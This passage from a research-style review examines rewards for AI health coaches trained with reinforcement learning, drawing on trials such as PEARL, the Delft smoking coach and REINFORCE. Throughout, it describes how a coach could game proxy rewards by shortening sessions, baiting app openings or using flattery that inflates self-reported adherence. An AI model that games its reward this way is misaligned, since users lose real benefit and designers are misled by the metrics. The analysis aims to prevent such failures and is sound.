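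Charness and Gneezy test crowding out against habit formation, for which they borrow a model from the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy. In the model, a person's utility $U$ depends on current exercise $c$ and on a stock $S$ of past exercise. Exercising more now leads to exercising more later if

$$(\sigma + 2\delta)\,U_{cS} > -U_{SS}.$$

$\sigma$ is how strongly the person prefers the present, and $\delta$ is how quickly the stock wears off. $U_{cS}$ is how much past exercise adds to the value of a further session, and $-U_{SS}$ is how quickly the value of additional past exercise falls. A month of paid visits creates a habit if it makes the next visit sufficiently more attractive. Both processes can operate at once, in different people or in the same person.

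Incentives can only crowd out motivation that already exists, so the effect should appear mainly in people who were already active. Both studies show signs of this. At 12 months in Singapore, the cash group was 42 minutes behind the Fitbit group among people who were active at the start and 14 minutes behind among the rest. In San Diego, regular gym-goers in the eight-visit group cut their visits by 0.20 a week, while regulars in the control group added 0.24.

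This evidence is thin. The San Diego comparison rests on 11 regulars in the eight-visit group and is at best marginally significant. Finkelstein and colleagues had not expressly planned to split people by activity level, and the confidence intervals for the two subgroups overlap heavily. Active people in the cash group were still 26 minutes ahead of active people in the control group (−13 to 64). If payment had destroyed much of their motivation, they should have been behind. The trial measured outcomes such as activity, weight and fitness, but not motivation, so the mechanism remains a guess. The studies also didn't test points, badges and praise, which an AI coach is more likely to give than cash.

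People may also do now what they would otherwise have done later. That should produce a dip soon after the early measurement and then a recovery, as happened in San Diego. Visits peaked in the last week of the requirement, when many students were still completing their eight visits, then dropped sharply the week after before settling well above their old level. A designer who checked only the peak week would have overestimated the programme, and might have abandoned it after checking only the following week. Moving effort forward cannot easily explain the Singapore result, since Finkelstein and colleagues took the late measurement six months after payment ended.

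### Reversals on online platforms

Large online platforms each run thousands of experiments a year, and in a few of these experiments, early gains clearly reversed. Sigerson and colleagues describe four that are relevant to coaching.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was above the control group's |
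| Facebook ranked posts with fewer quality terms, such as those against clickbait, for a random group of users | After a month, impressions were up about 0.4% | After two years, overall activity was lower |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was above the holdout group's |
| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | People put more effort into refining their searches | They came back less often |

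Early data would have made good changes look bad and a bad change look good. Facebook might have gone back to sending more notifications, and YouTube might have restored the tabloid videos, because the first few weeks showed a loss. In the other Facebook experiment, a worse feed looked like a small improvement. In the Bing case, a system rewarded for activity could have counted the extra searching as success, though this isn't a reversal of one measure, since effort and return visits are different measures.

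Against these cases stands the platform experts' view that reversals are rare. The experts also thought the published literature overstates them because a reversal makes a more interesting story, which is very likely true. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, in which the launch decision at two weeks agreed with the decision at two months 95% of the time. Researchers at Microsoft could not find one experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. The experts named three kinds of change where reversals are more likely:

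- changes to how a platform weighs the quality or relevance of content
- "hyper monetization" in games, which brings in more revenue at first and then drives players away
- some pricing experiments, which go wrong because customers book at different distances from the date of their stay

The Netflix figure is reassuring, but it only compares two weeks with two months. Facebook's group with fewer quality terms still looked better after one month but had fallen behind by two years. How reassuring the 95% is also depends on how many of the changes were worth launching. Five per cent of 200 experiments is 10 wrong calls, which could be half of the decisions that mattered if only 20 changes deserved a launch.

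Selection also makes the record harder to interpret. Teams usually stop an experiment early if its effect is very large, good or bad, and they reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. Sigerson and colleagues themselves say that systematic public evidence on how effects develop is scarce. Still, people who have seen a great many of these experiments mostly agree, and nothing in the health trials contradicts them outright, so it is reasonable to treat a reversal as the exception.

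Effects often change in size over time, and on platforms they can grow or shrink. After Pinterest introduced badges, the resulting gain in daily active users shrank from 7% to 2.5%. In an experiment that varied the number of adverts on Pandora, a music service, some effects were more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Experts estimated that changes to content ranking on social media take around a month to reach half of their eventual effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a seven-day experiment would capture only about 15% of it.

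### How far coaching resembles the exceptions

Facebook's notification experiment involved a decision very close to the one a messaging coach makes several times a day, and in both cases the benefit comes before the annoyance. A coach rewarded for app use has almost exactly Facebook's problem. A coach rewarded for steps is better protected, because people can't walk more just by looking at their phones more, but the coach could still learn to send too many messages.

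Conversational coaches resemble the content-quality cases. A language model can make a conversation longer or more pleasant without improving its advice, just as clickbait increased activity on Facebook for a while. A poor answer can also prolong a conversation because the person has to ask again, just as poor results made Bing's users search again.

The games case has a looser parallel in coaching. An exercise coach could set very demanding plans, produce several weeks of impressive activity, and then lose the people who can't keep up. This is only a plausible risk, since none of the trials described here tested it. The pricing problem has no close counterpart in coaching, although in both it and a shifted walk, the measurement window covers only part of what people do.

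The platform evidence from Sigerson and colleagues covers permanent changes, where the new ranking or notification rule stays in place while the long-run effect develops. Their finding that effects rarely change sign over time is therefore relevant to a coach that people will go on using, especially one rewarded for the behaviour itself, but it offers little guidance on what people do after a coach stops. In the Singapore trial, the cash group lost its lead over the Fitbit group only at the check made after payment had ended, so a designer who had watched the programme for all six months of payment would have had no warning.

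## Session completion, engagement and immediate behaviour as rewards

An AI coach can record whether a user finished a session, how much they used the app, and what they did in the hours after a message, all without asking them anything. Designers tend to consider this data first because it takes almost no effort to collect. But a coach can quite easily raise some of these numbers without changing how users live.

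### Completed sessions

A session might be a planned workout, a lesson or a call with a coach. The log usually records when it started, when it ended and whether the user finished. It doesn't record how hard they worked, whether they learned anything or what they did outside sessions, so someone who skips a workout to play football counts as a failure.

If completion were the only reward, the coach would learn to offer sessions that are easy to finish. Suppose people finish a 30-minute walk half the time and a 10-minute walk nine times in ten, and otherwise don't walk at all. The longer walk produces 15 minutes of walking on average and the shorter one 9, but the coach would always choose the shorter one. The logs would show the completion rate rising as the planned length fell. This pattern alone wouldn't prove the policy is bad, because a short walk may suit a beginner and be easier to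 repeat. The designer would also need to check total weekly activity. The coach might also time sessions for moments when people were about to exercise anyway, which would raise completions but not weekly activity.

In one randomised trial, an AI app had a much higher completion rate than a programme with human coaches, but outcomes were almost the same. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) reports that researchers referred 368 adults at risk of diabetes either to the app, whose reinforcement learning algorithm sent personalised notifications, or to the remote programme with human coaches. In the app group, 63.9% completed the year-long programme, compared with 50.3% of the human-coached group. After 12 months, 31.7% of the app group and 31.9% of the human-coached group had met a benchmark for reducing diabetes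 risk, based on weight, exercise and blood sugar.

Completion may still be useful despite this result. If finishing raised a person's chance of meeting the benchmark by 20 percentage points, the app's lead of about 14 points in completion would add less than 3 points to its success rate. The standard error of the difference in success is about 5 points, so the trial would probably have missed an effect that small. Completing an app programme also differs from completing a course of scheduled group sessions. The result is mainly a reason not to use completion to rank programmes that require different things of people, as two policies that set walks of different lengths do.

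A trial in people with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, raises the question of when to check such a signal. Oluwole, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Digital cognitive behavioral therapy versus Education for chronic pain in adults*, followed 359 adults with chronic pain. A scripted chatbot taught one group coping skills from cognitive behavioural therapy, such as questioning unhelpful thoughts, and taught the other group facts about pain and the disease. Both groups could also have 12 weekly sessions with a human health coach, a volunteer from the sickle-cell community. The main outcome was how much pain disrupted daily life (pain interference), measured on a scale with a population average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

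The two groups did about equally well, but people who had completed more coach sessions reported less pain interference at 12 months. Each additional 10% of sessions completed was associated with a further reduction of 0.73 points (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.12). The abstract's figure of 0.073 is for each additional 1%. For chatbot lessons, the reduction was only about 0.12 points per 10% and was not statistically significant.

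At six months, Oluwole and colleagues had found no significant association between coach sessions and pain. They suggest that skills such as setting goals need months of practice before they help. If so, a designer who checked coach sessions against six-month pain would have discarded a useful signal. But a significant result at 12 months and a non-significant one at six don't establish that the association grew. The analysis was exploratory, and only 203 people completed the 12-month follow-up. Those with a 12-month pain score had made more pain diary entries at the start (10 in two weeks, against 7 for the rest), so they may have been more diligent all along.

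The researchers also don't claim that the coaching caused the improvement, because the study had no comparison group without coaching. Someone whose health or home life was getting worse in the first three months would have missed calls, and might well have been in more pain nine months later whether or not the calls helped.

### App use

Researchers who study app use typically count log-ins, time spent and pages viewed, and often assume that more is better, according to *A Framework for Analyzing and Measuring Usage and Engagement Data*. *Using an Analysis of Behavior Change to Inform Effective Digital Intervention Design* notes that many log-ins may instead mean that a program is hard to use. Low counts can also mislead, since a person may read a notification on a locked screen and go for a walk without opening the app.

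A coach rewarded for app use would learn to send whatever gets people to open the app. It might send vague messages ("See how you did today"), set up streaks that people don't want to break, or ask questions that keep a conversation going. The logs would show more openings, many of them brief and within a minute of a notification, while a wristband recorded no more activity. People used Jörke and colleagues' exercise app heavily without a clear gain in activity, although nobody had trained its coach to prolong conversations.

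*The recent history and near future of digital health* nevertheless reports that many studies find heavier users do better. *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026), for example, counted the days on which 151 users of the diabetes app opened it during the first 11 months. The top third opened it on more than 175 days and the bottom third on fewer than 50. The odds of meeting the diabetes benchmark were 2.59 times as high in the top third as in the bottom third (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 6.01). The middle third did not differ significantly from the bottom.

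An odds ratio of that size can appear even if opening the app does nothing. Suppose half the users are highly motivated, so they open the app often and have a 40% chance of success, while the rest seldom open it and have a 20% chance. The odds of success are 0.67 for frequent users and 0.25 for the others, a ratio of 2.7. A coach that got everyone to open the app twice as often would not change either group's chance of success.

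Lalani and colleagues name motivation as a possible explanation. Age could be another, since the median age was 65 in the top third and 52 in the bottom third. They did not adjust for age because too few people had succeeded for the model to give stable estimates. They also suggest that weight loss could increase app use, since people who are losing weight may enjoy seeing the graph.

More important for an exercise coach, heavy users were not significantly more likely to meet the target for physical activity, which the researchers measured with a separate wrist monitor. The study is small, but it does not support using app openings as a reward when the goal is to get people to exercise.

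### When use should fall

Even if using an app helps, more use isn't necessarily better. *Developing and Evaluating Digital Interventions to Promote Behavior Change* (Michie, Yardley and colleagues, 2017) recommends that designers aim for "effective engagement", defined as enough engagement to achieve the intended result. One intensive period may be enough to teach a skill or start a habit, but other behaviours or other people may need short prompts for years.

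They also distinguish engagement with the technology from engagement with the change in behaviour. A person can stop using the technology and still keep up the new behaviour. If a walking coach teaches someone to plan walks around their own week, that person has less and less reason to open the app. A second coach that does all the planning may keep its users opening the app every day because they can't plan their walks without it. A learning algorithm rewarded for app use would learn to act like the second coach rather than the first. The designers of LowSalt4Life 2 expected a mild version of this problem in the last month of their study.

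In *Predicting Disengagement to Better Support Outcomes in a Web-Based Weight Loss Program*, Brankovic, Hendrie and colleagues (2023) show how easily a system can confuse the two kinds of leaver. They analysed data from 48,604 members of an Australian 12-week programme and trained models to predict who would be inactive the following week. A member counted as inactive if they did none of seven things, including writing in the food diary, viewing a menu or exercise plan, visiting the forum and entering a weight. About half the members were inactive by week 7. By week 12, 35% were still active according to the results section, though the abstract swaps the active and inactive groups.

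The models predicted inactivity well, mostly from how active people had been in earlier weeks. But a member who became inactive after learning to cook healthier meals would get the same label as one who had given up. The forecast could be very useful for prompting someone to call and ask how things are going, but using it as a penalty in a coach's reward would push the coach to bring both members back.

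There is some evidence that health improvements can last even when people use an app less. In *Long-Term Feasibility and Outcomes of a Digital Health Program*, Björnsdottir, Ulfsdottir and colleagues (2025) gave 38 people with fatty liver disease a 12-week app programme with a human coach. For the next six months, people could keep the app but got no coaching or new material. Only half were still using it in the final week. Average weight loss was 3.5 kg at 12 weeks and 4.0 kg at nine months, and liver fat also stayed down.

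But the early increase in daily steps did not last, so a designer would call the programme a success or a failure depending on the target. People who stayed active in the app also lost more weight than those who didn't, which again could be due to the app or to motivation. The study was industry-sponsored and had no comparison group, so its results can't show which.

Developers can't easily determine in advance how much use is enough. Effective engagement is defined by its result, so a usage log alone can't show whether someone has reached it. Michie and colleagues say that developers have to establish the amount empirically for each programme. This requires measuring the behaviour of people who have stopped using the app. Once developers know the effective amount, they could reward use up to that amount but not beyond it. Until then, they would do better to leave app use out of the reward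 and monitor it for signs that messages are annoying people or that the software has broken.

### The next day's steps

Steps taken soon after a message are closer to the goal, because walking is the behaviour the coach is meant to change. A phone or wristband counts them over a fixed window. The count misses swimming, activity without the device, and anything after the window closes.

A longer window solves part of the problem. A 24-hour step count would not reward the coach for moving a seven o'clock dog walk to six o'clock, but it can still reward a message that makes people walk so far today that they are tired for the next two days. A contextual bandit counts only today's extra steps. Even if yesterday's step count is one of its inputs, it treats the tiredness as context for choosing the next message and does not reduce the reward for the last one. If this were happening, step counts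 would dip in the days after the messages with the highest rewards.

The largest test of this kind of reward is PEARL, a trial that Google ran through its Fitbit app. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, enrolled 13,463 adults in the United States between February and June 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups for 60 days. The control group got no extra messages. The other three got one a day, at either 6 am or 3 pm, from the same library of about 155 messages on six themes, including planning, social opportunity and the benefits of exercise. In the random group, chance determined the theme and time. In the fixed group, a survey at the start determined the probabilities, so someone who reported trouble planning got more messages about planning. In the fourth group, a contextual bandit chose among the 12 combinations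 of theme and time.

The bandit's reward was the relative change in steps over the 24 hours after the message,

$$r = \frac{y - y_0}{y_0},$$

where $y$ is the number of steps in those 24 hours and $y_0$ is the person's average before the study for the same kind of day and starting time. Someone who usually walks 5,000 steps and now walks 5,500 produces a reward of 0.10. Each night, the system used the person's characteristics and recent behaviour to choose the next day's message, and once a week it retrained on everyone's data. Sending nothing was not an option, so the algorithm could not learn when to leave people alone.

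The reward combines the effect of a message with changes that would have happened without it. The control group's steps rose from 5,660 a day before the study to 6,050 in the first month without any messages from the trial, perhaps because of spring weather or because people who join a walking study are ready to walk more. The bandit group's steps rose from 5,606 to 6,282. More than half of that 676-step increase would probably have happened anyway, but the reward formula counts all of it as an effect of the messages. This does little harm when the algorithm compares one message with another, but a team that used the average reward to judge the coach would think it more than twice as effective as it was.

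The table shows the bandit group's lead over each of the others, in daily steps. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Bandit compared with | Month 1 (95% CI) | Month 2 (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | +296 (140 to 452) | +210 (46 to 374) |
| Random messages | +218 (64 to 372) | +147 (−15 to 309) |
| Fixed rules | +238 (86 to 391) | +135 (−25 to 295) |

The first month's results are good evidence for the 24-hour reward. They are averages over the whole month, so they include any tired days that followed the active ones, and the bandit still did better than every other group. Random messages had no detectable effect compared with no messages, and the fixed rules did no better than random messages, so the benefit seems to have come from learning which message to send.

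It is hard to tell how much learning produced the lead over the random group, because Lee and colleagues describe the share of random choices inconsistently. By their definition, the algorithm chose messages at random 70–80% of the time, but another sentence implies 20–30%. If the higher figure is right, the recommended messages were a minority but produced the whole lead, and a coach that followed its recommendations more often might do considerably better.

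The results for the second month are less clear. The main outcome was the change in steps in month 2, tested in four comparisons chosen in advance, and none was statistically significant. The lead of 210 steps over the control group was significant, but it was not one of those four comparisons. Lee and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 200 steps, so it could easily have missed a real advantage of about 140 steps over the other messaged groups.

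Lee and colleagues interpret the smaller lead as a sign of fading and suspect that the reward is the cause. They argue that an algorithm can't take account of whether people keep going if its reward doesn't depend on that. They are right about the algorithm, but the trial doesn't establish that the effect faded. When they modelled daily steps over the whole study, the bandit group's advantage over the control group shrank by 0.6 steps each day, with a confidence interval from a decline of 3.4 to an increase of 2.2 ($p$ = 0.70). Over 30 days, that is a loss of 18 steps, with an interval from a loss of about 100 to a gain of about 66. They add that even these intervals may be too narrow, because the algorithm learned from all its users together, so the users' results were not independent.

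Missing participants weaken the comparison with the control group. The analysis covers 7,711 of the 13,463 people enrolled, which is 57%, though the paper reports 68%. It excludes people who withdrew, had too few days of step data or did not meet the entry criteria. About 59% of the bandit group remained, compared with 55% of the control group. The bandit and fixed groups kept almost exactly the same share, so uneven dropout is less of a concern when comparing those two. Fitbit data also supplied both the reward and the final result. If a daily message reminded people to put the device on, some of the lead over the control group would come from recording more steps rather than taking more, though this would not explain a lead over people who also got a message every day.

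PEARL stopped measuring at 60 days, while participants were still receiving messages. Its results therefore can't show whether they would have kept up the extra 200 or so steps for six months, or for a week after the messages stopped.

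## Self-reported adherence as a reward

PEARL could reward steps because a wristband counts them. A wristband can't detect whether someone took the right tablet or wrote down their reasons for quitting smoking, so many coaches ask the user. *Medication Adherence Measurement in Chronic Diseases* found that researchers also used self-report questionnaires in 225 of 314 studies of whether people take their medicine.

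An answer at least concerns the behaviour itself, which an app opening does not. The trouble is that a coach can change the answer and leave the behaviour alone. Write a person's report as

$$Y = A + e,$$

where $A$ is true adherence and $e$ is the error. A constant error cancels out when the algorithm compares actions, but one that depends on the coach's style does not. Here are three invented styles for a medication coach:

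| Coaching style | True adherence | Average error | Reported adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | +5 points | 65% |
| Warm praise for success | 60% | +15 points | 75% |
| Plain, with help planning doses | 66% | +5 points | 71% |

A system rewarded on self-reported adherence adopts warm praise, even though the praise doesn't lead anyone to take more tablets. It also rejects planning help, which does improve adherence. Collecting more reports doesn't correct this, because it only increases the algorithm's confidence in the wrong ranking.

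### Where the error comes from

Some of the error in self-reported adherence comes from faulty memory. Someone asked on Sunday how many tablets they have taken since Monday will partly reconstruct the week from what they usually do. The timing of the coach's question affects this error, and an algorithm that could choose when to ask might learn to ask when people remember their week most favourably.

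People also like to please, so after a friendly conversation they find it awkward to admit that they did nothing, especially if the coach has just reminded them of a promise.

Other users give whichever answer ends the questions soonest. If "no" leads to three more questions about what went wrong and "yes" ends the conversation, people in a hurry will learn to say yes. This might appear in the log as very fast answers that are the same every day.

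Asking people about adherence can also change $A$ rather than $e$. A nightly question about tablets reminds people to take them. Their reports may then be accurate, but the gain may disappear when the questions stop.

### How far reports and devices disagree

The average gap between self-reported and sensor-measured activity varies widely. *Reliability and Validity of Self-Reported Questionnaires Assessing Physical Activity and Sedentary Behavior* compared several questionnaires with motion sensors in Finnish adults, and the questionnaires gave 27 to 81 more minutes of moderate or vigorous activity a day than the sensors did. Even 27 extra minutes a day adds up to 189 a week, which exceeds the 150-minute weekly guideline. Yet in *Validity and Reliability of a Self-administered Questionnaire for 24-hour Movement Behaviors*, a study of 35 people, participants under-reported such activity, so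 a designer can't correct self-reports by subtracting a fixed amount.

The gap between self-reported and measured adherence also varies for medicines. In *Overreporting of adherence to hepatitis C direct-acting antiviral therapy*, average adherence among people who inject drugs was 95.1% by self-report and 76.0% by an objective measure. A review of HIV treatment, *Discrepancies between self-reported medication in adherence and indirect measurement adherence*, found self-reports only about 4% higher than indirect measures across 30 comparisons, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Adherence to Oral Chemotherapy in Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia during Maintenance Therapy* reviewed 14 publications that used both self-reports and objective measures, and most found more missed treatment with the objective measures.

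A daily reward depends on whether each day's report is right, and reports can match a sensor on average while disagreeing with it on many individual days. Sundquist, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), in *Use of a Single-Item Ecological Momentary Assessment to Measure Daily Exercise*, asked 79 adults every evening for a year whether they had exercised for at least 30 minutes, and gave them a Fitbit to wear. People reported exercise on 37.5% of days and the Fitbit detected it on 32.2%, but the average kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.30. For someone with these average figures, the Fitbit would confirm about half of the days on which they reported exercise. Some of the unconfirmed reports were probably correct, because people had to take this model off to swim, and wrist sensors miss stationary cycling and strength training.

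The important question for training a coach is whether coaching changes the gap between reported and recorded activity. The randomised trial in *Fostering physical activity-related health competence after bariatric surgery* looks similar to the warm-praise example. People in an exercise programme raised their reported exercise from 87 to 154 minutes a week, while the control group's fell from 105 to 55, but the devices showed no such difference between the groups. However, people reported exercise, while the devices recorded physical activity in general, so the programme's sessions may have replaced other movement.

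Reviews of many trials give no clear answer on how often self-reports are inflated. Tarantino, Ntoumanis and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of booster strategies to promote physical activity maintenance*, estimate that calls, messages and other contacts after an exercise programme ends raised activity by 6% over the programme alone. They report clear evidence of an increase in trials that measured activity by self-report, which could reflect inflated reports or a real benefit. *Effectiveness of physical activity interventions delivered or prompted by health professionals* found that programmes in primary care raised the odds of meeting activity guidelines in trials that used self-reports (odds ratio 1.31), but the effect did not hold in trials that used devices. The odds ratio across all the trials was 1.33, so the device trials don't seem to have pulled the estimate down, and there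 may have been too few of them to show an effect.

Warm coaching doesn't always inflate self-reports. The best evidence for this is *Effectiveness of behavioural interventions with motivational interviewing on physical activity outcomes*, a review of a counselling style that relies heavily on empathy. For total activity, the pooled effect was larger in trials that used self-reports (0.53) than in trials that measured activity with devices (0.37). For moderate or vigorous activity, it was larger in the device trials (0.61 against 0.37). Neither difference was significant. But people designed all the programmes in these trials, and none of the trials used an algorithm that searched for whatever raised the reports most.

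### The Delft smoking coach

Researchers in Delft trained Sam, a text-based coach, on self-reports (Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman, 2022, *Addressing people's current and future states in a reinforcement learning algorithm*). Sam talked with daily smokers in up to five short sessions. In each session, it proposed a small activity to prepare for quitting or for becoming more active, such as listing and ranking reasons to quit. It then used one of five approaches: citing experts, citing people like the user, recalling the user's decision to quit, asking for an if-then plan, or no persuasion.

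At the next session, two to five days later, Sam asked how much effort the person had put into the activity, from 0 to 10. The algorithm turned the answer $e$ into a reward by comparing it with the mean answer $\bar e$:

$$r = \begin{cases} \dfrac{e}{\bar e} - 1 & \text{if } e < \bar e \\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } e = \bar e \\[1mm] \dfrac{e-\bar e}{10-\bar e} & \text{if } e > \bar e \end{cases}$$

With a mean of 5.5, an answer of 0 gives −1, an answer of 5.5 gives 0 and an answer of 10 gives 1.

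Albers and colleagues considered rewarding abstinence from smoking instead. They decided against it because the result would take a long time to arrive and other events, such as a cancer diagnosis, would also affect it. They argue that earlier research supports the links from thorough preparation to quitting.

The dataset covers 671 people and 2,366 attempts at persuasion. Sam chose its approach at random in the first two sessions. The researchers then trained four algorithms on 516 of those early attempts and assigned each participant to one of them. The simplest gave everyone the approach with the highest average reward. The second took into account the person's current state, such as whether they thought they could do the activity. The third also took into account which state the person was likely to move to next, and the fourth gave more weight to data from similar people.

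| Algorithm | Mean effort, first report | Mean effort, fourth report |
|---|---|---|
| Best on average | 5.55 | 5.59 |
| Current state | 5.54 | 5.46 |
| Current and future states | 5.48 | 5.88 |
| Future states and similar people | 5.45 | 5.11 |

The largest change, 0.40 points, is about 0.14 standard deviations. Planning for future states may have helped a little by the last session, but the evidence is weak. There is also no sign that reported adherence rose sharply over the sessions. However, this was only a mild test of that risk, because the researchers trained the algorithms once and did not update them, so the algorithms could not learn a way to raise reports and keep using it for months.

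Larger gains appear only in simulation. *Persuading to Prepare for Quitting Smoking with a Virtual Coach* (Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman, 2023) used the data to simulate 100 successive persuasion attempts. The mean reward was 0.17 under the best policy, 0.02 if Sam used every approach equally often, and −0.13 under the worst. These are forecasts of what people would report, and they assume people would respond to the hundredth attempt as they did to the first few.

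Sam complimented people who reported a lot of effort and expressed empathy to the rest. This gives people a reason to report more effort next time, but it shouldn't favour one approach over another because everyone got the same treatment. A bigger worry is that the approaches themselves could affect what people report. The simplest algorithm learned to remind everyone of their decision to quit, which may have made people try harder or may have made low effort more embarrassing to admit. It's impossible to tell which from the reports. The researchers sensibly told participants that their pay didn't depend on their answers. They also suggest adding more objective measures, although a sensor would detect little of some activities, such as putting up a personal no-smoking rule at home.

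Later work in Delft kept effort as an outcome. *Psychology-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situated Virtual Coaching in Smoking Cessation* (Albers, 2025) reports a study of 679 smokers and vapers in which psychology students wrote feedback to some participants. In simulations based on the data, more frequent human feedback generally led to more effort over time. That may be right, but people who expect a reply from a human also have more reason to exaggerate their effort. *Use Reinforcement Learning to Choose Activities for Preparing to Quit Smoking* (Zhang, 2024) gave equal weight to effort and to how likely people said they were to return. Combining these two self-reports doesn't protect against a wish to please, which would raise both.

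### A pill bottle instead of a question

The REINFORCE trial shows the benefit of measuring adherence with a device instead of asking patients to report it. Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, gave electronic pill bottles to 60 people with type 2 diabetes. For six months, 29 of them also received a daily text. A contextual bandit chose features of the text, such as whether it mentioned loved ones or the number of days the person had taken their medicine that week. Its reward was the share of the previous day's doses that the bottles had recorded.

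An electronic pill bottle records when it is opened but can't confirm that anyone swallowed the tablet. However, an AI coach can't add false openings to the record by complimenting the patient. People may take more tablets because they know the bottle is recording them, so Lauffenburger and colleagues gave bottles to both groups. Their results were similar when they excluded the first two weeks.

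Average adherence was 74.3% with the texts and 67.7% without, a difference of 6.6 points. Adjusting for initial differences between the groups raised this to 13.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). The result is encouraging but shaky, because adherence varied so much between people that the unadjusted difference has a standard error of about 8 points, and the adjustment roughly doubled the estimate. The control group also got no motivational texts, so the trial can't show whether any benefit came from the learning or simply from getting a daily text. Like PEARL, it measured behaviour only while the messages continued.

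### When people stop answering

Even honest reports can mislead if the people who send them don't represent all users. Suppose 100 people use a medication coach. Sixty take 80% of their doses, and 40 take 30%. Nobody's behaviour changes over 12 weeks, and everyone who reports their adherence tells the truth.

| Week | People doing well who answer | Struggling people who answer | Average report | True average |
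|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| 6 | 50 | 10 | 72% | 60% |
| 12 | 45 | 3 | 77% | 60% |

On a dashboard, this looks like a successful coach. As with missing activity data, an algorithm that skips the blanks can favour a coaching style that drives struggling people away. Counting every blank as zero makes the average fall from 60% to 43% and then 37%, which is wrong in the other direction. It also rewards the coach for anything that gets a reply.

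This much non-response is normal. Sundquist and colleagues got answers to 64% of their evening questions. In Delft, 760 people started the first session and 518 completed the fifth, so the flat averages for effort come from people who kept coming back.

### Deciding when to ask

Asking less often might keep more people answering, but it gives the coach less information about them. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends the Markov decision process to treat asking as a separate action. Each day the algorithm first decides whether to send a survey and then whether to send a walking suggestion. The survey reveals a hidden state, the person's commitment to being active, but may reduce their engagement later.

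Let $b$ be the algorithm's beliefs about the hidden state $u$, expressed as probabilities. Let $V_1$ be the best total reward it can expect from that point if it has asked, and $V_0$ the best if it has not. The gain from asking is then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[V_1(u) - V_0(u)\right]}_{\text{later effect of asking}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[V_0(u)\right] - V_0(b)}_{\text{value of knowing}}.$$

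The value of knowing is never negative, because the algorithm can always ignore the answer. The later effect can be negative.

Suppose, for example, that a suggestion scores 4 points with a committed person and −2 with an uncommitted one, and that the algorithm assigns each a probability of 50%. Sending the suggestion without a survey scores 1 point on average, while surveying first and sending it only to a committed person scores 2. The survey adds 1 point, so it is worthwhile if it lowers later engagement by half a point. If the probability that the person is committed is already 90%, the survey adds only 0.2 points and isn't worthwhile.

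Gao and colleagues tested the idea in 42 simulated environments, each built from one HeartSteps participant's data. When surveys did no harm, asking every day worked best. When they did some harm, selective asking worked best in settings where the person's commitment strongly affected whether a suggestion would help. In other settings, never asking worked best, partly because the selective algorithm needs time to learn that its questions do harm. Never asking did much worse when the algorithm could no longer infer commitment from how often people were active without a prompt.

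The model assumes that people always answer, and answer truthfully. If a user overreports adherence to please a warm coach, the algorithm's estimates would become confident but wrong. A designer could instead treat the answer as another noisy signal, but would need to know how noisy it is and whether the coach's style affects the noise.

### Using reports without being misled

The most direct way to find out is to check some of the reports against a device. The designer of the medication coach could give electronic pill bottles to randomly chosen users and estimate the average error for each coaching style. If the gap between reported and recorded adherence has a standard deviation of 20 points across people, 100 users on each style would give the difference in average error a standard error of about 3 points. That is small enough to detect the 10-point difference in the first example. Subtracting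 the estimated errors turns reports of 65%, 75% and 71% into 60%, 60% and 66%, which leaves planning help with the highest adherence.

People who know about the bottle may report more honestly than others, so this check probably understates the error. Pharmacy records could supplement it because they cover people without bottles, but they show only what people collected. The checks must also continue during training, because the algorithm may move towards coaching styles that were rare when the designer first measured the error.

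It also helps to ask about adherence in a separate survey, outside the coach's conversation. The survey can use neutral wording, take the same time whatever people answer, and offer no praise or sympathy. The learning algorithm can still use the answers, as long as the coach doesn't react to them. Loyal users may still want to make the coach look good, but they no longer get an immediate reward for a flattering answer.

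To correct for missing reports, the designer needs a model of who answers. In week 6 of the example, 50 of the 60 people doing well answered, but only 10 of the 40 who were struggling did. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its group's response rate counts each answer from the first group 1.2 times and each from the second 4 times, which brings the average back to 60%. As with the missing veterans, this works only if other records, perhaps of refills, can tell the groups apart. By week 12, three people's answers would have to represent 40 people, and phoning a random sample of the users who didn't answer would be better than any weighting.

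When the target is pain, mood or enjoyment, the person's own account is the right measure, and data from a device can't correct it. This applies to the weekly score for feelings about being active that ADAPT plans to use, and in part to effort in the Delft studies. A coach can still raise these scores without changing how anyone feels, so separate surveys and a model of non-response are just as necessary here. The questions should also be about the person's life rather than the coach, because "How much did you enjoy your walk?" and "How helpful was I?" can get very different answers.

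## User satisfaction ratings as rewards for language-model coaches

Chatbot developers routinely ask users to rate how helpful a reply was, usually with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These ratings are convenient rewards for training a language-model coach because they arrive within seconds and each applies to a particular reply, so developers don't have to work out which of several hundred replies deserves the credit. But a rating records the user's opinion of the coach and doesn't show whether the coach changed the user's behaviour, which is the designer's goal.

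### From a thumbs-up to a trained model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual training sequence. Developers take a model trained on a large amount of text, fine-tune it on examples of good replies, and then apply reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

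People can't rate the enormous number of replies this takes, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. If people have compared pairs of replies, the reward model gives each reply a score $r$ such that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

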